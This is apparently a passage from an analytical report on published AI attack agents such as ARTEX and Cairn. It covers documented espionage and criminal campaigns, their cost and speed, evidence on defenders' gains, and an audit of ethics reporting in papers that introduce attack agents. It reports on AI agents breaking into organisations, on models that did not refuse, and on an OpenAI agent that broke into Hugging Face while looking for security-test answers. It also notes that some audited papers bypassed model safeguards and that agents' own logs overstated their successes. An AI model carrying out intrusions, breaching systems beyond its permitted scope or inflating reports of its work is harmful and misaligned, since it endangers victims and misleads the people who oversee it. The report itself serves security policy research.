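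The security company CrowdStrike published a more detailed account in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese-linked espionage group that used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the attacks reached at least 14 countries in 11 days, starting on 17 October, and included extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. CrowdStrike could see this because the server that controlled the agents sometimes exposed its files and transcripts.

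Press reports differ greatly on how many of these attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets, which would be up to 70%. The larger figure may count weaker forms of access. Nine is the safer number, although according to Bot Mutiny, no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

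Other attackers used ARTEX to make money. Greig reports that Amazon found several Chinese-linked groups using it to steal login details for AI models and then running further attacks on the stolen accounts. Another campaign tried to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Cairn

Cairn is a general problem-solving program that attackers have adopted. The user sets a starting point and a goal, and AI agents work towards the goal, recording what they find for other agents to use. Its author, le1xia0, denies designing it for hacking attacks.

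In *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 25 operations that Chinese-speaking attackers ran in August and September. The attackers targeted at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at 10 of them. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China. Zorz (2026) summarises the findings in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*.

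Ten out of 19 is a success rate of 53%, but the true rate could be lower. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target.

A larger campaign came to light because its operator left Cairn control panels open to anyone on the internet. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) of the security company NorForge reported finding more than 20 probably malicious panels. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator or group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects, mainly against online shops and other businesses in the United States, Japan and Australia.

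Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) appears to describe the same operator. Reuters reviewed the Cairn activity itself and identified victims including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The full story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), says that by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. The success rate was about 8%, but both counts are minimums and some attempts were probably still running.

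Some of these breaches were minor. The home appliance company SharkNinja told Reuters that the hacker reached a separate site containing only product support information, and Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took overall.

Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups have abused Cairn. Sabin (2026) reports in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that Google also found it in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector.

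| Campaign | Tool | Targets | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, from CrowdStrike | ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | 9 | Confirmed activity after a break-in |
| Suspected Chinese intelligence collection, from Unit 42 | Cairn | At least 19 organisations | 10 | Unauthorised access or data taken |
| Mostly online shops, from Reuters | Cairn | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 | A breached site, whether or not data was taken |

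The success rates are not a fair way to rank the tools, because investigators counted different things, and the attackers chose different targets and probably spent different amounts of effort on each.

### Speed

The FBI's alert says that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. Canadian officials reported the same figure for access to cloud systems (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), so both may be describing the same incidents. The figure applies to the fastest cases, and the FBI gives no average.

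Cairn was often slower. Unit 42's 25 operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and successful break-ins in the campaign Reuters described typically took about 23 hours.

Human intruders can be quick too. CrowdStrike found in its threat report for 2025 that criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to another. That time is counted from after the break-in, so it isn't directly comparable with the FBI's three hours, but it shows that defenders had little time even before these agents appeared.

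Counting commands gives a more direct comparison, but the result depends heavily on the human baseline. bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI 'โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก'* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda's agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times the human rate. That implies humans issue about 40 an hour.

Unit 42 found that people worked much faster in a different set of attacks, which Dekel and Fakterman (2026) described in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) gives a median of 23.9 seconds between commands while a person was in control, or about 150 commands an hour without long pauses. In one of these attacks, an AI agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, or about one every ten seconds. By that comparison, the agent was only two or three times as fast as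 a person.

The difference between 37 times and two or three times may come partly from parallel work, since Vapor Panda ran many agents at once. An agent can also issue hundreds of commands that don't advance the attack. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that autonomous attacks generate a lot of suspicious activity, which could make them easier to detect, but that criminals may need only to steal something valuable before anyone stops them.

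### Cost

Fagerland estimated that the Cairn campaign against more than 1,200 sites used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Reuters gives this as about $50 per successful hack, which is the cost of the whole campaign, including failed attempts, divided by the roughly 100 successes. The cost per attempt was about $4, close to the $5 per project in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026).

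The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

$$\frac{\$4.17}{0.083} \approx \$50$$

A model that cost the same but succeeded twice as often would halve the price to $25.

The estimate covers only the cost of using the model, not servers, the operator's time or the work of turning a breach into money. Attacks on harder targets can also use far more tokens. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that one of Vapor Panda's intrusions used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $140, which is still very little for an espionage group.

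The groups that Amazon studied avoided even that cost by running their agents on stolen AI accounts, leaving the legitimate account holders or the model providers to pay.

Less valuable targets also become worth attacking when each attempt takes little effort. The FBI says that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. The separate SharkNinja support site fits that description, as does the vendor-run Cummins website in the Cairn campaign. A human intruder might not have thought either was worth a day's work.

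### Scale

Agents probably help attackers most by working in parallel. A hundred successful break-ins at 23 hours each would take one person 2,300 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks, without counting the failures. The Cairn operator had been attacking these sites for about three weeks. A skilled person might need less than 23 hours per site, but could not attack hundreds of sites at once.

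The other campaigns look similar. Unit 42 believes one operator or a small team was behind all 25 operations, which included attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks. Trent stresses that a person directed Vapor Panda's agents, so the gain was in how many intrusions that person could supervise.

It is harder to say how much agents have increased the total number of attacks. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies, but a spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Some of that increase may have other causes, such as new flaws in software like PHP. One attack in November infected about 178 major websites in less than a day by compromising a service they all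 used, and Sabin reports no sign so far that AI was involved.

The FBI also cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet in early November. This shows that the tool spread widely, but some of those pages presumably belong to legitimate testers. Fagerland found many apparently authorised tests among the open Cairn panels.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. In the notice, which did not name any victims, it called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

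### Skill

The FBI claims that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions, which sounds more alarming than CISA's view that attackers' techniques have not changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took CISA's view in the title of its alert, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

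These assessments are compatible because CISA and the NCSC describe the attacks, while the FBI describes who can carry them out. A beginner who uses an agent to exploit an old flaw would fit both descriptions.

Greig reports that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers using Cairn discovered a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several Asian universities. But this is a single reported discovery, and most of the flaws in the 25 operations Unit 42 described were old problems such as weak passwords and missing patches.

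The best field evidence for the FBI's claim is how little the operators had to write. Unit 42's attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The operator in the Reuters story described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In one attack, that operator's agents couldn't get in through a company's main application, so they looked for related systems and spent hours working out a subtle weakness in one of them. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools.

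So the agents supplied skill that the operators did not have to use. That doesn't mean the operators lacked it, and most of those we know anything about seem fairly capable:

- Vapor Panda has been active since 2021. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that the group probably adopted ARTEX to gain more access in less time, with no change in its mission.
- Unit 42's attackers ran a modified copy of Cairn with additional exploitation skills that the public version lacks. They also gave the agents network details and shared passwords for one target, which somebody must have gathered beforehand.
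- The operator of the 14 open panels appears to have automated the supply of targets, and had already checked that the shops on one list accepted orders.

The two notable campaigns the FBI cited don't settle the question either, since Microsoft blamed state-backed hackers for one and CrowdStrike could not identify the attacker in the other. Beginners may be less visible because security companies tend to write about important victims and known groups, and a beginner's attack on a small business may never reach an investigator.

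To find out whether agents reduce the need for skill, researchers would have to compare how similar people perform with and without an agent. Safety researchers call an increase in human ability from access to AI "uplift" (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Few public studies have measured uplift in hacking.

Before releasing its Llama 3 model, Meta ran one of the larger studies of whether a model helps people hack, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The participants were 62 employees, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group improved by a statistically significant amount, but everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have affected the results. The study also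 tested a 2024 chatbot, which could advise participants but did not carry out the attack.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) studied the agent framework Cybersecurity AI. An undergraduate with no hacking experience used it on practice challenges and tried to approach national competition performance. The student could try many strategies quickly, which may help beginners learn, but Schachner also describes problems with trust and dependence on the tool. The study can't show how much the agent helped because it had only one participant and no comparison with anyone working without the agent.

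There seems to be no public randomised trial of beginners using a current attack agent. A useful trial could give three groups the same isolated practice network, one with ordinary security tools, one with a general coding assistant, and one with a published attack agent running the same model as the assistant. The difference in results between the last two groups would show how much the agent's harness helps a beginner, which is what an author most needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

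### What incident reports cannot show

An incident report can't show what attackers would have done without the tool. Some of them would have built their own. In November 2025, before ARTEX existed, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had built an attack system around Claude Code, used it against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. A published agent saves a group like that development time. It matters more to people who could not have built one, but the reports contain the least information about them.

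Other attackers have used ordinary AI tools instead of purpose-built attack agents. Reuters reports that Russian-speaking extortionists broke into seven organisations using Cursor, an AI coding tool, so withholding attack agents would not have stopped them.

Most reports also leave out failed attempts. A usable success rate exists for the Cairn campaign only because its operator left the records open, and operators who do that may not be typical. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and assumed that state hackers would know how to secure their own. Unit 42 has since reported a suspected state operation that used the same tool.

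Even good records can overstate success, because the agents write them. In the evaluation of three penetration testing systems mentioned earlier, only about half of the reported successes were real. If Cairn's records were equally unreliable, the operator would have broken into about 50 sites, at a cost of nearly $100 each. Several victims confirmed their breaches to Reuters, so the real number of sites may well be higher. The companies that investigate these attacks also sell protection against them, so they have some incentive to stress the danger.

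None of these cases shows how much the harness contributed and how much the model did. The attackers Unit 42 described ran 13 operations on Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and 12 on two DeepSeek models, and neither developer's models refused. They appear to have switched to the stronger DeepSeek model for targets the weaker one had failed to compromise, so they evidently thought the model mattered. Nobody has published a test of those models on the same targets in a plain coding assistant. The attackers had also added their own exploitation skills to Cairn, so even a perfect count of their successes would not measure what le1xia0's original release contributed.

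## What released agents give defenders, and how to weigh the two

An attack agent that can break into other people's systems can also be used to test one's own. Authors mostly say they publish to prepare defenders. There is good evidence that AI helps people find and repair flaws, but hardly any of it comes from published attack agents. The best-documented gains came from programs designed to repair software, or from a model available only to selected organisations.

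### The case for publishing

The first argument for releasing agents is that they could make security testing cheaper. Penetration testers are scarce and expensive, and Happe and colleagues cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. They think agents could bring testing to organisations that can't afford it now. The attacker behind the large Cairn campaign paid about $4 per attempt for the model, and owners could test their own websites for about the same.

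However, a test only finds problems, and an organisation that can't hire a tester may not have anyone to fix them either. Companies can also sell cheap testing without publishing the code. Amazon, for example, has offered an automated penetration testing service since March 2026.

Security teams can also use agents for realistic practice. A team can run one against a copy of its network, see whether the alarms go off, and repeat the exercise after each change. It can study the agent's prompts and records to learn how such attacks unfold, then write rules to detect unmodified copies of the agent.

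A published harness with an open-weight model makes defenders less dependent on model companies. No provider can refuse their requests or close their accounts, and confidential data stays on their own machines.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, wrote *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos. The company argues that the ability to find flaws comes from a whole system, including the harness and computing power, so others will build comparable systems whatever Anthropic does. Open tools would give defenders the same kind of capability. Keeping a product's source code secret also protects it less than before, because AI can help attackers analyse the finished program.

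Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness, but its argument about privacy and inspection is sound. A bank or hospital may reasonably want to know exactly what a security tool does before giving it access to its network.

However, the Hugging Face post recommends semi-autonomous agents, whose owners decide in advance which actions the agents may take and approve certain steps. It advises against almost complete autonomy. ARTEX fits this recommendation poorly because it needs little from its operator.

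### The AI Cyber Challenge

The strongest evidence for openly published security systems comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. From 2023 to 2025, teams built programs to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and the other three were due to follow.

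DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task understates the cost of finding each flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, that is the cost per successful submission, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models and found 72 different flaws, which is about $5,000 per flaw. One team working alone might have spent less, since all seven were searching the same code. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

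After the final, specialists checked the suspected real flaws before reporting them, so maintainers would not have to sort through false alarms. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the specialists reproduced all 27 candidate issues. Some did not matter for security, and the projects had already fixed others.

The systems kept finding vulnerabilities after the competition. Woeste reports that one of them, FuzzingBrain, found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, during a follow-up programme with prizes. The two counts may overlap.

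Publishing the code did not immediately give everyone a working tool. Diecks (2026) explains in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that many of the systems depended on the competition's own infrastructure, so developers had to build a common framework for running them elsewhere. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, reworked its system so that individuals could use it. People also still have to check the patches. Diecks reports that researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automated test.

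Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to accept help. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not see how the system would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some were interested but could not get permission. Making a tool free would not solve any of these problems.

The benefit here did come from open systems, although the teams also used commercial models, with credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But these systems look for flaws in a program's source code and try to write patches, whereas an attack agent tries to break into a running network. The competition is therefore good evidence for publishing repair tools, but much weaker evidence for publishing something like ARTEX.

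### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. That was about 20 times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5, based on counts that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down 423 Firefox bugs by source. Claude Mythos Preview found 271, all fixed in a single release, and people outside Mozilla reported 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally among bugs found by Mythos, by other models, and by older methods. Mythos therefore found about 308 bugs, nearly three-quarters of the total.

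So most of the benefit came from a restricted model running in Mozilla's own harness. Publicly available models also helped. Mozilla first tried the harness with Claude Opus 4.6, which found many unknown flaws, and monthly fixes had already risen to 61 in February and 76 in March. Some of that increase probably came from flaws Anthropic reported directly.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. It bases this rating on the type of fault and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. A single high-severity bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla also learned from the search that one of those layers was working, because the harness's logs contained many attempts at a type of attack that Mozilla had blocked with an earlier design change.

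More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla says anyone can start with a simple harness and a modern model, but that each project has to build its own process for sorting reports and shipping fixes. An attack agent from a public repository would not have provided that process or the staff.

At curl, the small networking project that had struggled with worthless AI-generated reports, outsiders did most of the searching for vulnerabilities. Ending payments for reports did not noticeably reduce their number, according to Happe and colleagues. The reports later improved, and the maintainers began using AI tools themselves. Mozilla saw a similar improvement and credits both better models and better harnesses.

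Nobody has worked out how many of curl's useful reports came from open agents and how many from hosted models. The AI Cyber Challenge systems found issues in curl, so open tools contributed something. Nothing suggests that the improvement depended on a published attack agent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. This let them finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

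In *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, fdaudens recounts that the intruder was an OpenAI agent looking for the answers to a security test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, so the attacker had fewer restrictions than the defender, although both had started with commercial models.

This is the clearest case of openness helping a defender, but Hugging Face read its logs with an open-weight model and did not need a published attack agent. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run privately before an incident. Attackers can use the same model, as some of those running Cairn did.

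### When publication favours defenders

Attackers and defenders can both gain from the same publication, so showing that defenders gain something isn't enough to justify publishing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which one side gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI had released in stages. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed ideas from vulnerability disclosure, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these ideas applied.

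In their framework, publication helps attackers more if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders more if they did not already know about the problem, publication leads more people to work on it, and an effective solution exists that is easy to distribute.

The attackers who gain most are those skilled enough to use what the author publishes but not skilled enough to have produced it themselves.

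Software vulnerabilities usually meet the conditions for openness. Other people may well find the same flaw, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs install updates automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that had no simple, complete remedy short of replacing the system one building at a time. They thought AI misuse would often resemble the lock case because it can exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

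Unlike software vulnerabilities, attack agents have to be countered with many separate repairs, as with the locks. Defenders also learn less from the release of an agent than from the report of an unknown flaw.

A polished agent probably helps many attackers who could not build one themselves, because it takes little skill to run. A bare research harness may help fewer, because beginners would struggle to set it up and experts could rebuild it. As ordinary coding assistants improve, more people will be able to attack without a specialised agent, so publishing one will matter less.

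Authors sometimes argue that if they don't publish, someone else will. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because everyone in the field could use it to justify publishing. They suggest that each researcher ask what decision he or she would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for setting a publication norm, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of one more release, which may be small now that ARTEX and Cairn are in circulation.

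The framework covers only security, so it leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and teaching. It does allow for options between full publication and secrecy. For example, an author can put extra work into defensive tools and release only those. The AI Cyber Challenge did something similar by rewarding teams for patches.

### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) focuses on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Its six steps for assessing it were written for open-weight models but also suit a published harness. The table compares the paper's example of attackers using open models to search for vulnerabilities with an attack agent today.

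| Step | Open models used to find flaws, 2024 | A published attack agent, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or states search for flaws | The same attackers carry out whole intrusions |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers and Metasploit | They also have coding assistants and earlier agents |
| Describe existing defences | Layered security, bug bounties and defenders' own searches | The same, with AI helping vendors find more flaws |
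| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful misuse | Confirmed misuse of ARTEX and Cairn, but no comparison with other harnesses |
| Ask how easily defenders can respond | AI helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Easier for well-staffed organisations than for small ones |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Plausible for Mozilla, doubtful for many small organisations |

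Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in their example to be low. That judgement can't simply be applied to attack agents, because the evidence of misuse has changed and one of its main assumptions looks weaker. Hugging Face could see its own logs, as Kapoor and colleagues expected of a defender, but could not use the best models to read them.

Existing defences still help a great deal. fdaudens describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which models try to turn known flaws into working exploits. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 with several standard protections switched off. Switching those protections back on stopped most of the successful attacks, but not all.

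The test is most useful for finding gaps in an argument. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The incident reports on ARTEX and Cairn would also be incomplete, because they don't cover what the attackers would have done otherwise. The same standard should apply to claims about benefits. Nobody has counted how many weaknesses owners fixed because of the apparently authorised tests with Cairn, or how many they would have found with another tool.

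Even a complete analysis would not be enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not include a way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it leaves out what people lose if the release never happens.

### An illustrative break-even point

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the benefits of a released agent to defenders and to attackers might balance. Suppose 1,000 organisations are exposed to attack and, without the release, intruders breach 2% of them, or 20. After the release, some organisations use the agent to find and fix their flaws before anyone attacks. Intruders breach none of these organisations and 8% of the rest.

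If *f* is the share of organisations that fix their flaws in time, the number of breaches after release is:

$$1000 \times (1-f) \times 0.08$$

| Share that fixes its flaws first | Organisations still exposed | Breaches after release | Change from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 80 | +60 |
| 30% | 700 | 56 | +36 |
| 75% | 250 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 8 | −12 |

The release does more good than harm only if more than 75% of organisations fix their flaws first. This break-even point depends on how much the release raises the breach rate among the others:

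$$f^* = 1 - \frac{\text{breach rate without release}}{\text{breach rate among the unfixed after release}} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.08} = 0.75$$

If the agent only doubled the breach rate, to 4%, half the organisations would have to fix their flaws. If it raised the rate tenfold, to 20%, 90% of them would have to.

A vendor's patch can reach a large share of users because one team does the difficult work for everyone. Mozilla put fixes for 271 bugs into one Firefox release, and users only had to update, without needing to know about the bugs.

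An agent may find a weak password at one company, a forgotten server at another and a badly configured service at a third, so no single update can fix everything it finds. Each company has to run the agent, understand the result and make its own repair, and a later run may find something else. Some of these problems could affect many companies through the same product, and the vendor can help with those.

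Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the systems vulnerable to the PHP flaws may never get the free patch, so reaching 75% looks ambitious for repairs that each organisation has to work out for itself. The comparison is rough, since the real break-even point for an agent could be much lower or higher.

The model also makes repairs look too effective, because intruders can still breach an organisation that has fixed the flaws an agent found. If they breached 1% of such organisations, the break-even share would rise from 75% to about 86%.

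The breach rates also change. If other people's agents raised the rate without this release from 2% to 4%, and the rate after release stayed at 8%, the break-even share would fall to 50%. A better model could raise both rates. If many organisations made repairs, attackers might also concentrate on those still exposed, which would raise the 8% rate.

The model also assumes that repairs come before attacks, but intruders were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. A company that needs three months to approve a change could suffer a breach while still preparing the repair.

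The model also counts every breach equally, though access to a hospital's records is far more serious than access to a product-support website. A fall in total breaches could hide an increase at organisations with the fewest staff. The model also leaves out an agent's value for research and training.

Finally, the model compares publishing only with doing nothing, but authors have other options. They could give the agent just to organisations that want to test themselves, and some of these could fix their flaws without every attacker getting a copy. Breaches might then fall even if the share making repairs were well below 75%.

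## Ethics review of papers that introduce attack agents

University researchers built many of the first attack agents, and their careers depend on getting papers accepted. The most prestigious venues in computer security are conferences, which review every submission and can refuse a paper on ethical grounds. This gives conferences some power over academic authors that nobody had over ARTEX's developer.

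### How a conference checks ethics

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers, in which conferences announce their rules, and interviewed 20 security researchers. They found that the leading conferences first mentioned ethics in 2013 and began setting up ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees linked the committees partly to a scandal over a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project.

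The process usually starts when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. One or two members of the ethics committee then read it and send the authors questions through the submission website. The committee can recommend rejection, but the conference chairs decide. The chairs have sometimes published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics.

A paper can fail ethics review because its authors harmed people during the research, did not tell a vendor about a flaw, or left out a required ethics section. USENIX Security first required one for its 2025 conference, and it rejected more than 20% of the first round of submissions, mainly because the section was missing.

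Ethics committees usually see only the papers that reviewers flag, and some interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethical problems. Committees can also disagree. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds.

The review comes after the researchers have finished the work, as it did with the H5N1 papers. Some junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee earlier. Senior interviewees said such a service had existed but closed because few people used it.

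### What six conferences required in 2026

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. Four of them, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS, are the field's leading conferences. The other two, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, are regional offshoots of IEEE S&P and CCS. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference required the item only from some papers or merely encouraged it.

| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
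|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
| Benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Potential for misuse | Conditional | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
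| Ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |

All six conferences reserved the right to reject papers that did not comply. But EuroS&P and AsiaCCS each gave ethics only a sentence or two, so authors had little idea what to write.

USENIX Security had the most demanding rules. Authors had to consider everyone the research might affect, before and after publication, and describe which harms they had reduced and which remained. They also had to explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. The guidelines warned authors not to start with the decision they wanted and then look for an argument to support it, and added that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish.

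IEEE S&P also required an ethics section, but authors who saw no ethical issues could write "None". In its paper template, CCS referred authors to USENIX Security's policy. It added that approval from a university ethics board was neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. Such boards mainly protect people who take part in research, and testing an agent on the researchers' own machines may involve no participants.

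No conference required every paper to discuss misuse. A thorough account of harms would include misuse, but authors who see their agent only as a testing tool might leave it out.

For 2027, USENIX Security has made the ethics section optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects established research methods to need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or substantial risks. That seems sensible for most papers, but authors could treat an attack agent as established penetration testing research even when a new model has made it much more dangerous.

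IEEE S&P has moved in the opposite direction on misuse. Under its 2027 call for papers, submissions that introduce new tools, including new modes of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. This is the closest any of these conferences has come to a rule written for attack agents.

### The audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito also checked what researchers had reported when they introduced attack agents. They searched Scopus, a database of published research, and selected 35 of 215 results. Scopus misses many preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, so they also looked at papers citing either of two early studies and selected another 19 from 186 candidates. The 54 papers date from 2023 to 2026.

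They assessed each paper on eleven points. Ten came from the conferences' 2026 rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. They added the eleventh, the effect of future models.

| Point | What the papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had a separate one; a further 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| People affected and benefits | All named at least one group that would benefit; 56% named two or more |
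| Benefits and harms | 44% described both; 7% weighed them explicitly and explained the decision to proceed |
| Dual-use risk | 57% recognised it |
| Future models | 17% discussed their effect; 4% said that they would increase the potential for abuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 91% described at least one measure |
| Ethics-board review | None of the nine papers that might have needed one reported it; one other paper reported a screening |
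| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | The only paper that found new ones told the vendors |
| Disclosure of safeguard bypasses | 17% bypassed a model's safeguards, and none said they had told its provider |
| Release of code | 39% published it; a further 11% published only the prompts; 7% withheld it or restricted access for security reasons |
| Advice for defenders | 24% gave general advice; 7% gave advice specific to attacks by language models |

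The main finding is that 57% of the papers mentioned that criminals could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted three mitigations as concrete: telling a vendor or model provider about a problem, withholding or restricting the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models.

Most of the safeguards applied only to the researchers' own experiments. For instance, researchers ran the agent on an isolated network or had a person approve its commands, but neither measure restrains a criminal who downloads the agent.

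The size of the gap depends on what counts as mitigation. If general security advice counts, the share rises from 15% to 33%. Such advice arguably should count, because the agents mostly used known techniques that ordinary precautions can stop. But defenders already had that advice, so repeating it in a paper probably adds little protection.

Happe and Cito also tried the most generous reading they could, assuming that all authors who had not released code were trying to prevent misuse and that authors who protected their experiment had recognised the dual-use risk. Even then, 96% recognised the risk and 70% acted on it.

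Only 15% of the papers in the audit gave preparing defenders as a benefit, although Happe and colleagues say this is researchers' main motive. By contrast, 72% cited the shortage of testers or the chance to make security testing more widely available. Only 31% included attackers in their analysis of who might be affected.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Happe and Cito measured what authors wrote, which may differ from what those authors did. Some may have withheld code for fear of misuse without giving that reason, or warned a company privately. Happe and Cito describe missing information as a gap in reporting and do not accuse anyone of misconduct.

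Happe did the main coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers with the same instructions, and both authors reviewed every disagreement. This probably caught slips, but it is weaker than having a second person code all the papers independently. Some categories require judgement, such as whether advice to defenders is general or specific to language models.

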